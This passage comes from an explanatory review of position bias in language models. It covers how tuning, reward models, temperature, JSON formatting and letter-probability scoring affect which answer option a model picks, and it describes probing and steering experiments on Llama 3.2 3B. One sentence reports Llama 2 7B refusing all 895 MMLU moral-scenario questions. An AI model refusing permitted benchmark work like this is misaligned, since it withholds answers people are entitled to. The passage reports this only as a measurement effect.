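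How much tuning helps a model choose between answer options may depend on the kind of tuning data. BLOOM's developers tuned it on a wide range of existing language tasks, and its accuracy on ARC more than doubled. LLM-jp's tuning data consisted mainly of general instructions and conversations, and a model may learn little from these about comparing options. This explanation is only plausible, because the two models differ in many other ways.

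None of the JBBQ pairs developed a center bias, as no model chose the second position more than 39% of the time.

### Favourite numbers

Tuning does seem to make models avoid the ends of the range in a different task, picking a random number. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked 15 base models and their tuned versions for a random number between 1 and some limit, such as 30. He calculated the probability of every number directly rather than sampling answers, so chance didn't affect the results. Tuning made the probabilities less even in all 15 pairs. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, half the summed deviation from an even spread rose from 0.135 to 0.966 for numbers up to 30, and the tuned version gave nearly all its probability to 17.

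The base models already gave the lowest and highest numbers only 30% to 60% as often as the average number in between. The tuned models gave them at most 0.1% as often. A model that treated answer positions the same way would have a center bias.

But Ansari's experiment had no answer options or positions, and the models' favourite numbers avoided the ends of the range without always being in the middle. Between 1 and 5, the most likely answer was 3 in 30 of 33 tests of tuned models. Between 1 and 10, it was 7 in 28 of 33, and between 1 and 100, the most common favourite was 42. Numbers such as 7 and 42 also have associations in ordinary text that the third place in a list lacks. The results show that tuning can turn a mild preference into a near-certain choice, but whether it does the same to a preference for certain answer positions is untested.

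### Which stage of training matters

In one stage of tuning, many developers train a reward model to score answers as human judges would, then tune the language model to produce answers that score highly. If the reward model gives higher scores to options in certain positions, the language model could learn to choose those positions. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models and found position bias in both multiple-choice questions and free text.

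They could reduce it without retraining. A reward model represents each answer as a list of numbers, h, and the researchers looked for a direction p in that space that tracks position. They then removed it:

h_new = h − (p · h) p

The success of this intervention on the reward model suggests that much of the bias lies along a simple direction. It doesn't show that language models tuned with the reward model had picked up the bias, so the reward model passing the bias on remains a possible mechanism.

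Researchers can test whether pretraining or tuning matters more for a bias by swapping the tuning data between models. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this with OLMo-7B and T5-11B in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They tuned each model on its own instruction data and on the other's, using three random seeds for each combination. They then measured 32 biases known from psychology, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the question pulls the answer towards it. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same tuning data, so Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source.

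That conclusion may not apply to answer positions. The scores compare a neutral prompt with one that contains, for example, a misleading number, and don't measure the effect of reordering the options. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, and T5's design showed no primacy in the recall experiment. If the two models favoured different positions, the swap could rule out the tuning data as the cause, but it couldn't show whether the cause was the pretraining text or the reading direction.

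Olmo 3's developers released a version from every stage of training, so researchers can follow how a single model changes. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) gave these versions 4,442 prompts, such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", 30 times each. They counted a prompt as biased if the model gave the same answer more than 65% of the time. To test how stable these answers were, they also put each prompt into 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation.

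| Version | Biased prompts | Favourite survives rewording | Favourite depends on wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 17.8% | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After tuning on example answers | 35.8% | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After all tuning, including rewards | 51.5% | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Tuning on pairs of better and worse answers came between the last two rows and raised the total to 46.2%. Almost all of the increase was in favourites that depended on the wording, while most of the stable ones were present before tuning began. The stable favourites were also more likely to match the pretrained model's top answer. Position preferences depend on wording too, so they could develop in the same way, with a few dating from pretraining and tuning adding others that change with the wording. But Vo and colleagues deliberately used only open-ended prompts, so Olmo 3 was not picking from a list when it kept choosing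 the monarch butterfly.

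## What the way of producing the answer contributes

A trained model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a separate step turns those probabilities into an answer. Users and researchers can change that step without changing the model. They can ask for step-by-step reasoning, which often makes accuracy more even across answer positions. They can also make the choice of tokens more or less random, ask for a particular format, or read the probabilities directly instead of letting the model write.

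### Temperature

The temperature, T, controls how closely the choice of tokens follows the model's probabilities. If pᵢ is the model's probability for token i, the software picks that token with probability

pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

At a temperature of 1, sampling uses the model's own probabilities. Higher temperatures bring them closer together, and lower ones move them further apart. The temperature formula is undefined at 0, so a temperature of 0 means always picking the most probable token.

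Suppose a model gives four answer positions probabilities of 22%, 30%, 28% and 20%. At a temperature of 2, each probability is replaced by its square root, and the results are rescaled to add up to 100%.

| Temperature | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Summed deviation D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.50 |
| 1 | 22% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 0.16 |
| 2 | 23.5% | 27.5% | 26.6% | 22.4% | 0.08 |

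At a temperature of 0, the model always chooses the most likely position, even if it leads by only two percentage points, so the answers don't show how the model's preference is spread across positions. At a temperature of 1, this model has a mild center bias, with 58% of its choices in the two middle positions, but at 0 it seems to favour only the second.

At a temperature of 0, a model chooses the second position every time only if that position is the most probable on every question. If the second position is the most probable on 60% of the questions and the third on the other 40%, the model's choices split 60–40 between them. Tang and colleagues used a temperature of 0 throughout, which may have exaggerated their models' preferences.

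*From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) shows the same sharpening in product choices. At temperatures below 1, the model chose the dominant option, Pampers at 31 cents, too often. The paper also notes that temperature affects every token the model writes, including those before the choice. A different opening in a longer reply can therefore change the probabilities of the options.

Raising the temperature had opposite effects on the two models that Eicher and Irgolič asked to pick three items from a list. Gpt-3.5-turbo returned the first three items in order less often, while claude-instant-1.2 did so more often. Both changes could arise because a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Gpt-3.5-turbo favoured early items, so more even probabilities would move its choices towards the end. In lists of five, excluding replies that repeated the first three items, the last position's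 share of its picks rose from about 5% at a temperature of 0 to 15% at 1.5. An even spread would give 20%. Claude-instant-1.2 avoided the first position in short lists, so more even probabilities would lead it to pick that position more often. However, its avoidance of the last position hardly changed with temperature.

In other experiments, changing the temperature had only small effects. When Blankenstein and colleagues raised it from 0 to 2 for gpt-3.5-turbo's choice of online services, the model's combined bias towards certain services and positions fell only from about 0.350 to 0.285. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open models score texts from 1 to 5, with a description of each score in the prompt. They rotated the order of the five scores so that each appeared equally often at every position. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position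 and Gemma 3 27B the last, which it chose 31.4% of the time on one set of news summaries. For all six models, the bias was about equally strong at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.

Temperature makes little difference if a model gives nearly all the probability to one next token. With a probability of 97% for one position and 1% for each of the others, the model picks that position 97% of the time at a temperature of 1 and still 77% of the time at 2. The top probability can be even higher in tuned models. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the tuned Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely opening token for maths solutions a probability of 99.5%. Xu and colleagues' models also wrote detailed feedback before the score, and that feedback may have nearly settled the score.

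Another common setting, top-p, removes the least likely tokens before the software picks one. Blankenstein and colleagues found that it had almost no effect on bias. Ansari calculated its effect on random numbers up to 30 and found that a typical setting added a median of only 0.035 to half the summed deviation, so the uneven choices came mainly from the models' own probabilities.

### Choosing and formatting in one step

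Programs that use a model's answers often need structured output, a fixed format such as JSON with named fields. Eicher and Irgolič compared two ways of getting it. In the two-step version, the model picked three items in ordinary text, and a second request converted its reply to JSON. In the one-step version, the model picked the items and produced the JSON in a single reply.

Picking and formatting in one step increased primacy bias in both models. When the June 2023 version of gpt-3.5-turbo chose among numbers, separating the steps reduced the share of replies that repeated the first three items by 37% to 81%, depending on the temperature and list length. It is unclear from the paper whether these are relative reductions or percentage points. Claude-instant-1.2 almost never repeated the first three items in the two-step version, but in the one-step version it did so about as often as gpt-3.5-turbo.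 Its primacy bias therefore came almost entirely from having to pick and format in one step.

Eicher and Irgolič suggest that formatting adds to a model's "cognitive load", and that the model compensates by falling back on a simple habit, as people do. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation, and the two versions differed in more than the number of steps. According to the published code, the one-step prompt listed the options a second time, as permitted values. A model could therefore have met the format's requirements by copying the first three values, without comparing any items. Repeating the options in the two-step prompt as well would show how much the repetition contributed.

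Asking for JSON in the prompt is different from constrained decoding, in which software blocks every token that would break the format. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives the rule for the tokens that remain:

new probability = old probability ÷ total probability of all permitted tokens

If A was twice as likely as B before other tokens were blocked, it still is afterwards, so the blocking can't create a preference between them at that step. But it can force the model to choose where it would otherwise have begun an explanation. The field names can also influence the choice, because the model reads them before filling in the fields.

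The closest recent test, in *When the Judge Acts* (Seo, 2026), asked Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model, to choose the best of three or four images for a request such as a Chilean family lunch. The model picked the first image 48.8% of the time when its JSON reply had to include a choice and a full ranking, and 44.8% when it had to include only a choice. Choosing evenly across positions would have given 27.8%. Dropping the ranking therefore removed little of the bias, but both versions used JSON, so the test can't show how the model would have chosen in ordinary text.

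Two other papers compare JSON with ordinary text but don't measure position bias. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested whether emotional stories sway eight models' decisions to approve or deny requests, and the format changed the result by only 0.2 percentage points. In *Constrained Decoding* (2026), six small Qwen models reasoned freely before answering, and their answers were at least as accurate in JSON as in plain text. This fits the idea that formatting does little harm once the model has made its choice.

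It is unclear whether current models show the large effect that Eicher and Irgolič found in two models from 2023. This also matters for the writing task. Tang and colleagues asked for JSON in their prompts, so some of the position preferences they measured could come from composing and formatting the questions at the same time.

### Letter probabilities and written answers

Researchers who compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the first token of the reply get an answer even if the model would have written something else. Suppose the first token is "Sure" with a probability of 99.5%, A with 0.3%, B with 0.1%, and C and D with 0.05% each. Rescaled to add up to 100%, the letters have 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, which looks like a strong preference for A even though the full reply might be "Sure! The answer is C."

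Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, compared the two methods on MMLU with four instruction-tuned models. They told the models to reply with a single letter and used a classifier, trained on hand-labeled replies, to identify the option each written answer chose. They also shuffled the options several times and measured how much the answers varied, using the entropy

H = −Σ P(a) log₂ P(a)

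where P(a) is the share of the shuffles in which the model gave answer a. H is 0 if the answer never changes and 1 if it is split evenly between two options.

| Model | Methods disagree | Accuracy, letter → written | Entropy, letter → written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 53.2% → 53.6% | 0.52 → 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% → 47.6% | 0.96 → 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% → 43.1% | 1.04 → 0.68 |
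| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% → 50.8% | 0.87 → 0.56 |

For Gemma and both Llama models, the written answers were more accurate than those taken from letter probabilities, changed less with the order of the options, and had a lower standard deviation of recalls. Mistral usually began its reply with a letter, so the method mattered little. For Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B, the written answers were even less biased than letter probabilities corrected with PriDe.

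Reading the probabilities at the wrong token was only part of the problem. Gemma often began with "Answer:", which made the letter the third token, and Llama 2 began with a space. Reading the probabilities where the letter appeared made the results slightly more stable, but still less stable than the written answers.

Part of the improvement for Llama 2 7B may come from refusals. The model refused to answer any of the 895 MMLU questions about moral scenarios, so its recall was zero at every position and its bias score was zero, the best possible score. Refusing a question in every order of the options also lowers the entropy. Refusals can't explain Gemma's improvement, because Gemma rarely gave an answer outside the options. Higher accuracy probably accounts for some of that improvement.

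*MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark about the morals of fables, states that the two methods give identical answers at a temperature of 0. This is true if the first token is a letter, but not if the model starts with "Sure". A simple check is to add up the probabilities of the permitted answers before rescaling them. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how small this sum can be in *Scoring the Wrong Question*. Their prompt quoted an exam question and asked how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly, with five numbers to choose from. In one case, Qwen3 4B gave the letter A a probability of almost 100%, because it was about to answer the quoted question instead. The five numbers had a combined probability of about 5 in a trillion, but rescaling would still have turned them into a forecast.

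The two methods can also agree. When three Qwen3 models answered ordinary reading-comprehension questions in the same study, the letter with the highest probability matched the written answer in every case where the researchers could identify one. The disagreement in the 2024 study therefore depends on the model and the prompt, and one can't subtract it from other results as a fixed error. Guo and colleagues found that beginning the model's reply with words that lead into the answer raised the typical combined probability of the permitted answers above one half for all nine models they tested.

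This makes some older findings less certain. Zheng and colleagues used letter probabilities for all their open models, including tuned ones such as vicuna-v1.3-33B, whose bias may have been smaller in written answers. The results for base models are less affected, because these models don't reliably follow a request to write an answer. Gpt-3.5-turbo's preference for C isn't affected, because it appeared in written replies.

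Newer work still relies on letter probabilities. *Bits or permutations?* uses them for small models and acknowledges that the 2024 findings matter for this choice. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) studies models that make quick decisions without writing any text, so the letter probabilities are the final output. A bias in them affects the decision directly, whatever the model might have written. The paper finds that order mostly determines which option the model picks from the few it rates highest when it sees each one alone.

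### Before the options exist

In the writing task, the position of the correct answer becomes visible only when the model writes the options. Tang and colleagues tested whether the model's internal state already indicates that position while the model is still writing the question. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, to use the numbers representing a token in one layer to predict whether the correct answer would end up at A, B, C or D.

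The main test used the prompt that asked for balanced answer positions and applied probes to the last token of each question, before the model had written any option. For every model tested, the probes did better than both random guessing and always naming the most common position. Their score was the macro-F1, which gives all four positions equal weight, so a probe can't score well by predicting only the most common one. Later tokens in the question usually gave better predictions than earlier ones. In Llama 3.2 3B, the signal was strongest in layers 14 to 16.

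A successful probe doesn't prove that the model has chosen a position, because the probe could be relying on earlier answers or the subject. The model wrote its questions in lists, so its earlier answers were in its context. If it was balancing the positions by repeating A, B, C, D, the previous answer alone would predict the next one. The subject could also help predict the position, since the models favored A in mathematics. Probes also worked with the standard prompt, so the balancing instruction can't be the only source of the signal, but the signal could still come from the subject or earlier answers. Requesting one question at a time and training a separate probe for each subject would remove both of those sources.

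Steering tests whether the signal affects the position. Tang and colleagues took 200 questions for which Llama 3.2 3B had named A as the correct answer and tried to move the answer to B. They averaged the model's internal states for questions with the answer at A and for those with the answer at B, and subtracted one average from the other:

v = average state for B − average state for A

They then added a multiple of v to the state h of one token in the question and let the model continue:

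h_new = h + αv

The effect was largest at the second-to-last token of the question, in layer 13, where 22.2% of the answers moved from A to B. Random changes of the same size moved between 8% and 10% of the answers. Tang and colleagues suggest that the last token worked less well because it is usually a question mark, which carries little meaning.

The comparison with random changes is good evidence that the direction of v matters, and so is the movement of answers mainly to B. In the most precise layers, up to 16% moved to B, while an average of 3% to 6% moved to each of C and D. If steering had only disturbed the model and made it choose a new position, C and D should have gained more.

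The intervention was very strong, however. By the paper's formula, α = 1 turns the average state for A into the average state for B, but the 22.2% result required α = 400. Even then, most answers did not move to B. The experiment covers one small model, and the 22.2% is the best result from many combinations of layer, token and strength, so it probably overstates the typical effect.

Some of the answers moved as intended. For a question about the study of organisms and their environment, the steered model kept the wording, listed "Ecology" second instead of first and named B as correct. In other cases, steering changed more than the position:

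- A question about the world's largest desert became one about the largest continent, with Asia at B.
- A question about the largest island kept its wording, but the options became four oceans.
- A question about the heat released when a substance melts kept its wording and its options, but the model named B as correct instead of A, which made the answer key wrong.

Steering sometimes produced meaningless symbols as well. The 22.2% figure is how often the named answer changed from A to B, so it seems to include wrong answer keys and replaced questions. Tang and colleagues don't report how many of these changes kept the question valid and moved its correct answer to a new position.

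The question in the title of their paper is whether models plan answer positions, but the authors write that their results are not definitive evidence of explicit planning and prefer to speak of "implicit planning-like mechanisms". The experiments support the more limited conclusion that Llama 3.2 3B's internal state during the question can influence where the correct answer goes. That influence could come from a general lean towards one position as easily as from a decision about the particular question.
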